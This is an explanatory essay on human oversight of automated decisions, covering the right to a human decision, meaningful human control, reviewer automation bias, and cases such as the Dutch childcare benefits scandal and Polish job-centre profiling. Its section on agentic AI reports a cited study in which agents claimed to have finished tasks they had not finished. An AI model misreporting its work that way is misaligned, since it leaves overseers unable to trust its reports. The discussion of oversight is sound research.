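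The same difference matters when a court decides what somebody did. If it fined people because of statistics about their group, behaving well would not protect them, and the fines would give them no reason to behave well. Huq accepts this point but thinks it applies to few of the machines that governments use, since most predict what people will do. A machine can also examine individual evidence, as the friend did.

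The last candidate is harm to society as a whole. Involving a person makes each decision more expensive, which slows institutions down. A tax office that can open an investigation for a few cents will open more of them. Human discretion also lets the law adapt to cases lawmakers did not foresee. Machine learning, meanwhile, favours states and large companies that already hold a lot of data. Huq takes these worries seriously but doubts that scattered individuals asking for reviews can shift much power. They may have more effect than Huq expects, because thousands of people exercising a right can make a bad system too expensive to keep.

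Huq would not automate decisions for which there is too little data or no measurable outcome, or those with an ethical component. The Regulatory Review, which is sympathetic to Huq, also stresses that he is not calling for indiscriminate automation. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. If they are right, Huq's ethical exception covers most of the decisions in dispute.

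Bail illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Whether a defendant will flee is a matter of prediction, but how great a risk of flight justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted is a moral question. A judge can answer that question in each case, or a legislature can answer it once by setting a threshold that a machine then applies. Huq's position is most convincing when legislators are willing to state the threshold publicly and defend it.

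### What would replace the right?

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The system would have to use sound training data, meet normal industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. Under this right, Anna could not demand that a loan officer decide her case, but she could challenge the bank for using a model that ignores illness. If she won, the correction would help every applicant in her position, including those who never complained.

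The drawback is that she would have to find a fault in a model she can't see. To persuade an officer, she needs only her own story and perhaps a letter from the hospital. A case about training data might also take a year, and she wants the van by the wedding season.

Adam-Prassl also rejects the right, but is more concerned with what people can do than with how well the machine is calibrated. Adam-Prassl argues that the law should foster human agency rather than protect human decisions as such, by giving people ways to shape automated decisions as well as contest them. At Anna's bank, customers might be involved before the loop by having a say in which facts the model may use. After the loop, Anna could challenge the bank's refusal, and above it, a regulator or the board could withdraw the system.

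This would give her more influence than a right to have an officer click "refuse", but it would require institutions to do much more. Each part can also become a formality, just as human approval can. For example, a bank could invite customers to a consultation and ignore them. The old right is attractive partly because ordinary people can understand it and notice when it is denied.

### When is an appeal worth having?

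Both proposals leave open how much human review is worthwhile, and Huq thinks that adding it can do harm. Catherine Taylor deserved to win an appeal, but Huq also imagines "Elizabeth Taylors", people who appeal even though the machine was right to refuse them. A human reviewer will believe some of them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against their children's deserved low grades and sometimes succeed.

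Whether appeals help on balance depends on how often officials and the machine make mistakes, and on who appeals. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 600 of them qualify. Officials get 20 per cent of cases wrong and a machine gets 10 per cent wrong. The machine refuses 60 people who qualify, and half of them appeal to an official. Officials also get 20 per cent of appeals wrong, so they correct 24 of those 30 cases. The machine rightly refuses another 360 people. Some of them appeal, and officials wrongly pay one in five of those who do.

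| Arrangement | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid | Total errors | Harm, if a wrong refusal counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide | 120 | 80 | 200 | 440 |
| Machine decides, no appeal | 60 | 40 | 100 | 220 |
| Machine decides, 50 unqualified people appeal | 36 | 50 | 86 | 158 |
| Machine decides, 180 unqualified people appeal | 36 | 76 | 112 | 184 |

If every error counts the same, appeals do more good than harm as long as fewer than 120 unqualified people appeal, so they help when 50 do and hurt when 180 do. But refusing someone who needs the money is usually worse than paying someone who doesn't qualify. If it is three times as bad, appeals are worth having in both cases.

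The general rule is that appeals reduce harm when

*w* × (1 − *r*) × *A* > *r* × *B*

where *w* is how many times worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong payment, *r* is the reviewers' error rate, *A* is the number of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *B* is the number of rightly refused people who do. With 180 unqualified appellants, the left side is 24*w* and the right side is 36, so appeals help as long as *w* is greater than 1.5. Huq's warning is correct in principle, then, but it has less force wherever a wrongful refusal does serious damage.

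Officials who decide everything do worst here because they make twice as many mistakes as the machine. If their error rate fell below about 6 per cent, both in first decisions and in appeals, they would do less harm than the machine does even with appeals. An office could also have officials check every machine decision, but *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives reasons to doubt that this works.

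The example leaves out how long people wait, which would count against the officials if they were slow. It also assumes that reviewers know no more than the officials did the first time. An appeal that brings in new facts, such as Anna's hospital stay, should produce fewer mistakes.

Huq would rather spend the money on audits. If 40 of the 60 wrongful refusals happened because the model ignored illness, adding one field to the database could help all 40 people, while appeals could help only those who complained. But someone has to discover the problem first, and a series of appeals that all mention hospitals is a good way to do that. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help diagnose such problems.

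### Is moral agency worth some avoidable harm?

The arithmetic assumes that only the number and seriousness of errors matter. Some philosophers doubt this. They argue that if machines come to make better decisions than people, people must either hand those decisions over and exercise less moral agency, or keep making them and accept avoidable harm.

A common theological explanation of why a good God allows evil is that human freedom is valuable enough to justify the evil that free people do. Someone who would keep human officials, even though they make more errors than automated systems, makes a similar judgement about the value of deciding for oneself. The comparison is imperfect because people who delegate a certain kind of decision keep their free will and can in principle start making those decisions again.

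People have also given up this kind of agency before. Someone whose brother has been murdered may not decide what happens to the killer, because grieving relatives are poor judges in their own case. Most people consider this an achievement of law, although the relatives lose a decision that was once theirs.

The strongest objection to accepting harm to preserve human agency is that some people keep the agency while others suffer the harm. In the welfare example, officials would keep using their judgement, but 60 more eligible people would go without their benefit. A patient could rightly be angry with a surgeon who refused a safer technique because choosing the incision was morally enriching. If agency can justify the harm at all, it does so most easily when the person exercising it also bears the risk. A woman can reasonably ask for two radiologists and no AI to read her scan, provided this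 doesn't lengthen the queue for everyone else, but she has no similar claim to impose that arrangement on other women.

Decisions about one's own life are different because part of the value of a career, for example, comes from having chosen it, whereas the value of a correct diagnosis depends very little on who made it. A machine might be better than most people at predicting which career or marriage would make them happy, but few would conclude that it should choose for them.

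The case for delegating a decision also depends on what it would save. A hospital that could prevent deaths by automating a decision has a much better reason to do it than a bank that would only save on salaries. The dilemma can therefore have different answers in different fields, and a country could let machines read scans while keeping people in charge of parole.

One argument for human agency is also about preventing harm. If nobody reads scans without help for twenty years, there may be nobody left who can tell when the machine is wrong, much as the pilots of Flight 447 had little practice at flying by hand when they needed it. A health service could preserve the skill by having radiologists read some scans without the machine. Based on the Swedish figures, doing this for 5,000 women would find about seven fewer cancers at screening. Some of those tumours might never have caused harm,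 and the practice might save more lives later, but the women whose scans were used would have a fair claim to be asked first.

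## What makes human control more than nominal?

A radiologist who could no longer read a scan without the machine could still sign the report. The signature would show that a person took part, but not that they were in control. The missing element is usually called "meaningful human control". Campaigners and diplomats coined the phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. Italian writers such as Fossa and colleagues call it *controllo umano significativo*, and Ragone has proposed an Italian legal variant.

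The leading philosophical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It begins with ways a person can be in the loop without being in control. The person may press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, or may have real power over the outcome but badly misjudge what the system can do.

### Guidance control

Philosophers of free will had already asked what it takes for people to control their own actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow an answer from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who described "guidance control" in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action when two things are true of the process that led to it:

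- **It responds to reasons.** Across a wide enough range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would have led the person to act differently.
- **It is the person's own.** The person has taken responsibility for deciding in this way, knowing that it affects the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects.

Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble outside and know that they ought to help, but be unable to leave the house however good the reasons for going out. They therefore lack guidance control. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's, so the victim lacks ownership. Ownership is also why someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the outcome.

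Fischer and Ravizza were describing a process inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to include machines and other people. A benefits office, for example, decides through its database, software and staff, so one can ask whether that whole arrangement responds to reasons (the condition they call tracking) and whether anyone has taken responsibility for it (tracing).

### Tracking and tracing

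A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. The term comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Applied to a decision, the test has two parts:

1. If there were good reason to do X, the system would do X.
2. If there were no good reason to do X, the system would not do X.

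A system's good record does not prove that human control over it is more than nominal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. In the familiar case of drunk driving, the driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot whose equipment leaves no way to avoid a collision may be responsible for not checking it before take-off, unless the designers made it impossible to check.

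It matters that the same person understands both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No one in this case is in control, even though no one intends any misuse.

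### Two minutes to confirm a fraud score

Suppose software in a benefits office gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. When a claim scores above 80, an official called Luca has two minutes to confirm that the office should suspend payment. He handles about 200 files a day.

One of them belongs to Marta, who has left a violent husband, moved into a refuge and opened a bank account that he can't see. Many of the past fraudsters in the software's training data had also changed their address and bank account shortly before the office caught them. The software gives Marta a score of 91. Her file contains a letter from the refuge, but reading the whole file would take a quarter of an hour, and Luca confirms the suspension without doing so.

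The arrangement fails the tracking test. The reason to suspend a payment is that the claimant is probably cheating. Marta isn't cheating, but the office suspends her payment because the score responds to changes of address, much as the wolf detector responded to snow. Luca would not have suspended it if he had known about the refuge, but he had no time to find out.

It also fails on tracing. The developers know that the software does badly with people who have just moved, but they expect officials to catch those cases. Luca knows that he will have to answer for the suspensions, but his manager has told him that the software is "95 per cent accurate", and he has never seen a calculation of how many flagged claims are honest. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent and the software is right about 95 per cent of both honest and fraudulent claims. It will flag 190 fraudulent claims and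 490 honest ones, so more than seven in ten flagged claims will be honest.

Luca did cause the suspension, since Marta would have kept her money if he had clicked "reject". But his power over the result did not amount to meaningful control.

### The same software, redesigned

The office could keep the software but use it differently. A high score would open an enquiry, and payments would continue in the meantime. People who had moved in the past three months would get no score. Luca would have 20 minutes for each file and would see which facts raised the score. He could phone the claimant, and he could close a case without asking his manager. Elena, who runs the fraud unit, would have studied the test results, including the 490 honest claimants. She would choose the cut-off, knowing she would have to defend it.

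Because Luca now handles 20 files a day, the office must either pay for nine more people like him or open far fewer enquiries and let more fraud through. But Marta's claim would never receive a score, and if it did, Luca would have time to read the letter.

Claims with low scores are paid overnight without an official looking at them, but these payments can still be under meaningful human control. They go out because Elena decided, knowing roughly how much fraud the software misses, that honest people should not have to wait for their rent money. If she found a fault or the law changed, she would change the payments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people can control an outcome without being near it in time or space.

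They don't think following an official procedure is enough, however. A procedure may require a general to assess a weapon's accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering and its operators' training, but the general may not be able to assess all three. If Elena signed off on the test results without understanding them, the overnight payments would no longer be under meaningful control, even though the software worked as before.

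The rule about people who have just moved illustrates another of their suggestions, which is to keep a system away from situations it handles badly. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it has its own lane.

### Four properties, and how much of each

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build from directly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turn them into four properties, which the two versions of the fraud system possess to very different degrees:

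| Property | Two-minute check | Redesigned system |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral limits on where and how the system may operate | Any claim can get a score, and any high score can stop a payment | No scores for people who have just moved; no score can stop a payment |
| People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | Luca takes a high score to mean probable fraud | Luca sees what raised the score and knows when it misleads |
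| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires | Luca answers for files he can't read | Luca can investigate a case and close it |
| Clear links between what the system does and people who know they are responsible | A log records Luca's click | Records lead from each enquiry to the cut-off and to Elena |

The third property comes with the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply it to software that rates job applicants from their facial expressions, words and tone of voice in a video interview. A manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off on the software's list is not exercising meaningful control.

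All four properties are matters of degree. A system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful control, but having all four doesn't guarantee that it is. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues don't specify how much of each is enough. Luca would have more control with ten minutes than with two, but we can't tell from their account when his approval stops being nominal. This is awkward for courts, which have to rule one way or the other, though they already manage with standards such as "reasonable care".

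### Agents that act all day

AI agents are harder to control in this way because they may take hundreds of small steps, with no single decision for a person to confirm. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason, such as short notice or a full diary. But by the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students, whom the leader is committed to supervising. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of the agent, while a periodic review might come too late for the students.

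Baum and colleagues explain the failure using Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between near and distant reasons. The agent tracked the full diary, a near reason closely tied to one action, but missed the commitment to students, a distant reason that bears on the whole week.

Baum and colleagues propose exercising much of the control before the agent starts. The research leader writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may not do, what to consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when to hand the matter back to her. Afterwards she reads its records for patterns and revises the agenda. They conclude that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent if the available technology can't make it follow such an agenda or can't produce records that she can read. The records also need checking, because agents in a study they cite reported finishing tasks that they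 had not finished.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes a case in which oversight of this kind worked fairly well. Its author had AI systems build an entire mobile app and did not read any of the code. The systems provided screenshots and gave reasons for each technical choice, and the author tested whether users could do everything in the specification. The author could verify that the app served its purpose, but could only read and dispute the technical reasons, not verify them. This gives real control over what the app does for its users, though a flaw that leaked their data could pass every test.

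Other proposals concentrate on tracing. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) calls for records that make responsibility measurable and traceable and allow people to intervene. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would hold every agent in a chain responsible for the work it passes on. Such measures would help investigators find where a failure began. But records can't ensure that somebody understands the system well enough to prevent the failure, which is what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want from tracing.

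### Can anyone measure control?

One way to test for tracking is to change the reasons and see whether the decision changes. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) tried this with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each model had to decide whether a self-driving car stuck behind a cyclist should overtake across a double solid line. Overtaking was illegal, but most of the experts consulted recommended it.

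The models never overtook in 30 runs of each set-up when given only a description of the task. The researchers then added 13 kinds of human reasons, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness. When they also told the largest model to reason in steps, it overtook in all 30 runs. The smallest model overtook in at most 11.

The researchers next tested the model with another car approaching. They estimated a 12 per cent chance that it would overtake the cyclist when the car was very close and a 74 per cent chance when the car was further away. A sensible driver would also be more likely to overtake when the car was further away. But limiting the model's explanation to a few sentences cut the 12 per cent chance to 0.2 per cent, even though the length of an explanation is no reason for or against passing a cyclist. The limit may have left the model too little room to process the relevant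 reasons. Without the limit, answers took around 17 to 20 seconds in the researchers' earlier tests, which is a long time when driving.

The experiment shows that stated reasons can change what a model does, not just how it explains itself. But the researchers always added all 13 kinds together, so it can't show which ones mattered. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) turns reasons such as obeying traffic law into formulas that score a car's possible paths. This makes the trade-offs visible, but someone still has to choose the formulas. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) separates moral reasons, such as respecting regulations, from strategic ones (going home), tactical ones (overtaking) and operational ones (steering). A car could track some of these and not others.

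Asking people whether they feel in control is easier but may be misleading. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator, where 24 people drove a partly automated car that would hit a motorcyclist without warning unless they intervened. After each drive, they rated how much control, understanding and responsibility they had felt. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour but confirmed only one. The more the driver and the car steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them.

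Contrary to expectations, drivers who felt more in control tended to react more slowly. The car's settings never adapted to anyone, so drivers who felt understood were mistaken. The sample was small and came from one university community, so the study may have missed other links. Still, if Luca said he felt in control of the fraud scores, that would be weak evidence that he was.

### Whose reasons count?

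Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but don't specify whose. The reasons may be an operator's, a programmer's or a legislator's. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise notes that tracking need not involve direct human action, because the will behind a system may be its designers' or lawmakers'.

This means a minister who wanted to save money by stopping honest people's benefits could have meaningful control of the system that did it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. In their example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control and plainly guilty. Control can be meaningful even when it is used for bad ends, which seems right, since the minister's control is part of what makes the minister blameworthy.

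Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds that "reasons" in the account can mean either whatever motivates people or what really counts for or against an action. According to Baum and colleagues, Veluwenkamp thinks a system must track the second kind, but sees that tracking then no longer helps to identify who is responsible. For example, everyone has a reason not to leave an innocent woman without money, so a system that responds to this reason is not responding to anyone in particular.

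Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons come with a role. As head of the fraud unit, Elena has a particular duty to find fraud without impoverishing honest claimants, so a system that tracks those reasons tracks hers. The reply works less well when roles conflict. If the finance ministry wants savings and the welfare office wants prompt payment, someone has to rank the two. Marta has the most at stake and no role in running the system, so her interests count only if the people in charge take them into account. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would include affected people in setting the system's moral limits, which would give claimants some say.

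### Answering for what one could not stop

Suppose Sofia, one of the developers, realises that the software fails people who have just moved. She warns the director, who launches it anyway. Sofia understands the system and knows that people may hold her responsible, so she seems to satisfy the tracing condition, even though she could not stop the launch.

The problem goes back to Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. They ask whether the process behind an action would have responded to different reasons, but they don't require that the person could have brought about a different outcome. Omitting that requirement may be acceptable when the process is a person's own mind, but it is much less acceptable when the process is an office with a director in charge.

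Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues answer this well with their rule that responsibility must not exceed authority. Sofia had no authority over the launch, so the director is responsible for it. The rule also protects Luca, who in the two-minute version had authority but not the ability to use it, by adding a requirement that the tracing condition, as originally worded, doesn't clearly contain.

Like Tigard, Baum and colleagues hold that someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame. They reason that whoever sets an agent's agenda had an earlier chance to take precautions, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm. It is fair to demand an explanation from Elena, who chose the cut-off, but not from Luca if he had no say in how the office used the scores.

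### Does the account allow full automation?

If the overnight payments are under meaningful human control, overnight suspensions could be too, provided the software tracked the right reasons and Elena understood it. Anyone who wants a person to consider each suspension will think this account of control is too permissive.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the implication even for weapons. They think current robots would fail their conditions on an unpredictable battlefield, but leave open the possibility that a future, highly autonomous weapon could meet them in suitable operations. Their conditions also rule out much automation, including any system that nobody involved can understand. An automated suspension system would have to respond correctly to refuges, hospital stays and employers' mistakes, reliably enough for the purpose. An error rate that is tolerable for suspending library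 cards may be far too high when people would lose their rent money.

They also describe tracking and tracing as necessary but not sufficient conditions. Someone who agrees with Susienka that Marta is owed a person who bears the moral weight of the decision can add that as a further requirement. The account of control neither supports nor rules out this addition, because it is about whether people direct a system and can answer for it, which can be true even if no one has thought about Marta.

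Control exercised from a distance is also easy to fake. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written agendas and inspection reports can be produced just for show, and Elena's office could produce both without anyone reading them. They answer that a real agenda contains reasons that others can question, and that real inspections lead to revisions. An outsider could therefore check whether the office's inspections have ever led to a change. If a year of reports has led to no change in the cut-off or the list of people exempt from scoring, the software may be unusually good, but more likely nobody is checking it.

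## Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Institutions that have a person review a machine's decisions expect that person to catch its mistakes. In the fictional example, Luca missed one when he suspended Marta's benefit, but real officials might be more careful. Researchers studying real reviewers in laboratories, hospitals and welfare offices have found that people often accept a machine's wrong answers and also overrule many of its right ones.

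### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as Luca did. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. Luca would make this second error if he ignored an obvious fraud because the software had scored it at 20.

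A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covered studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review explained automation bias in terms of attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling, and they skip their own checks most often when overloaded.

Expertise does not prevent this. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience.

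*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives an idea of how often wrong advice changes an expert's mind. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The question was whether each sample was above or below 25 per cent. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts switched to the AI system's side of that line 67 times, correcting a mistake of their own in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38.

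Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of the total. The rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher, because the total includes every case in which the system was right or already agreed with the expert, and so could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not make the experts give way more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger. The sample was too small for firm conclusions about this.

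Disagreeing with a machine usually takes more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Luca can confirm a suspension with one click, but he would need a quarter of an hour to find a reason to reject it.

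### Overruling a right answer

A reviewer who distrusted every output would avoid automation bias but could still do a lot of damage. Green draws on experiments he ran with Chen on how people use risk scores. The scores made people's predictions more accurate on average. But people were bad at judging which scores to trust, so when they departed from a score, they usually made the prediction worse. They also showed racial bias in how they used the scores.

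In a later experiment, Green and Chen found that participants making simulated bail decisions gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, when they were shown a risk score. The participants did not notice the change. A real judge might also consider that a defendant would lose their job if jailed, but the score does not include that.

Whether a reviewer improves on a machine depends on how many of its errors they catch and how many of its correct decisions they spoil. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrules 5 per cent of the correct decisions. That fixes 30 cases and spoils 45, so the total number of errors rises from 100 to 115. In general, review reduces errors only if

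*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *s* is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils.

This condition gets harder to meet as machines improve. If the system made only 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same reviewer would fix 6 of them and spoil 49 correct decisions. To reduce the total number of errors, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 0.6 per cent of the correct decisions. The EDPS recounts that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed a version of this problem in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine's work.

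Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often reject an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which raises the number of people in jail. Judges also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. One likely reason for the general harshness is that the press may report it when a released defendant commits a crime, while nobody finds out which jailed defendants would not have committed one.

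Some reviewers do correct the machine. Green notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse.

### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

Legislators often want human review in order to prevent discrimination. To test whether it does, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an unusually large experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

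The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. For the hiring part, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending part, each received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to return. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" system took gender and nationality into account, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The "fair" system ignored both.

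Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. A third had no AI advice, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one. The researchers told users which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how closely people followed the advice. They were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without AI, the professionals on average favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they still favoured Germans but no longer women. With the generic system, they discriminated against both women and Italians.

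Yet the professionals did not follow either system very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

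The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. A recruiter who preferred men still tended to choose men, whichever system gave the advice. An applicant could therefore suffer from both the machine's bias and the reviewer's.

EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is fair, but the experiment does not show that the generic system would have been better without reviewers. The reviewers ignored so much of its advice that they probably weakened its preference for men. The payments may also have mattered, because the generic systems predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 92 per cent against 85), which gave the professionals a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice.

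Real employers create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said their role was to represent their company, and they were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override a system and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

### Six changes in a thousand

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. It calculated a score from the answers to 24 questions about things like age, disability, work experience and willingness to move. It put about a third of people in the third profile, for those furthest from finding work, and in practice most of them got no help. The counsellor who did the interview could change the result.

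Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed the software's result in 0.58 per cent of cases. About half of the counsellors had changed a result at least once, so they knew they could. The low rate doesn't by itself prove that counsellors were careless, because an excellent tool would need few corrections. But if the software was wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases, counsellors who changed about six results would have left about 94 errors in place even if every change was right.

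There are good reasons to doubt that the software was excellent. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, reports that Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work.

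Counsellors had little time to question a result. In 2014 they had an average of 234 unemployed people each. Interviews took an average of 5.2 minutes that December, which left about 20 seconds for each question that the software could not answer from its own records. By 2015, 69 per cent of interviews lasted four minutes or less.

The software also discouraged disagreement. Counsellors had to type a justification to change a profile but not to accept it, and a warning reminded them that the system recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change, and the EDPS says some local managers discouraged or banned changes.

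The counsellors had even more influence than the figure of 0.58 per cent suggests, because they exercised much of it before the software calculated a score. They decided how to explain the questions and which of the listed answers came closest to what a person had said. The list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor might enter "too much competition" for a homeless person, while another might make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out that the unemployed person could not see which answer the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal.

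So people used their judgement where nobody could check it, but seldom where the rules called for it. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research has focused too much on the reviewer's mind. She finds that in the Polish case, policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all shaped how well staff could oversee the system.

Institutions outside the job centres corrected the machine. A digital rights group, the Panoptykon Foundation, forced the ministry to disclose the scoring rules. In 2018, when the software had been sorting people for four years, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have set out which data the tool could use, and the government decided to abolish it.

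### Reviewing a file without knowing what is wrong with it

The Dutch tax authorities introduced a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013. It gave each application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applications with a low score went through automatically, and those with the highest scores went to a civil servant for review.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the civil servants did not learn why the model had chosen an application. Knowing that a file's only unusual feature is a foreign passport would let a reviewer see that there may be nothing to investigate. A reviewer who knows only that the score is high will look for a problem, and most files contain some flaw. A missing signature was enough for the authorities to reclaim every euro a family had received.

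Payments also stopped as soon as the model selected an application, so families lost money before anyone had reviewed their applications. The tax authorities had to show that their new methods recovered enough money to cover their cost, and a civil servant who cleared a family would have recovered nothing.

Later steps involved even less judgement. If officials had labelled someone a fraudster and the person owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence, and the family lost the right to repay in instalments. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by June 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

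The model and the officials' lack of information were only partly to blame, because officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Some called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Giving such officials more time and freedom to overrule the model might have produced more discrimination.

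Amnesty gives no figure for how often reviewers in the Dutch case cleared people whom the model had wrongly selected. But the case does show that manual review can fail to protect people even when every high-risk case is reviewed. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

In Australia, staff had more information but little reason to use it. Between 2016 and 2019, the Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. The EDPS says that staff could in theory override these notices, but that performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and that many processed them without a proper review.

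### Losing the skill to disagree

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by relying on a machine is a 2025 study of doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues looked at four centres that had introduced such a system. They wanted to know how well the doctors did *without* it, so they compared unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

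| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The 19 doctors were experienced, and the fall of six percentage points is large. If AI caused all of it, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients they examined without AI.

But the study was observational, and without random assignment the two groups of patients may have differed. Every patient had an unassisted colonoscopy before the AI system was introduced, but only some did afterwards. If doctors used AI mainly for patients who seemed likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for some differences and the association remained, but seasonal changes or other trends could also explain part of it. Three months is also a short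 time, and the doctors might have recovered their skill once they noticed the problem.

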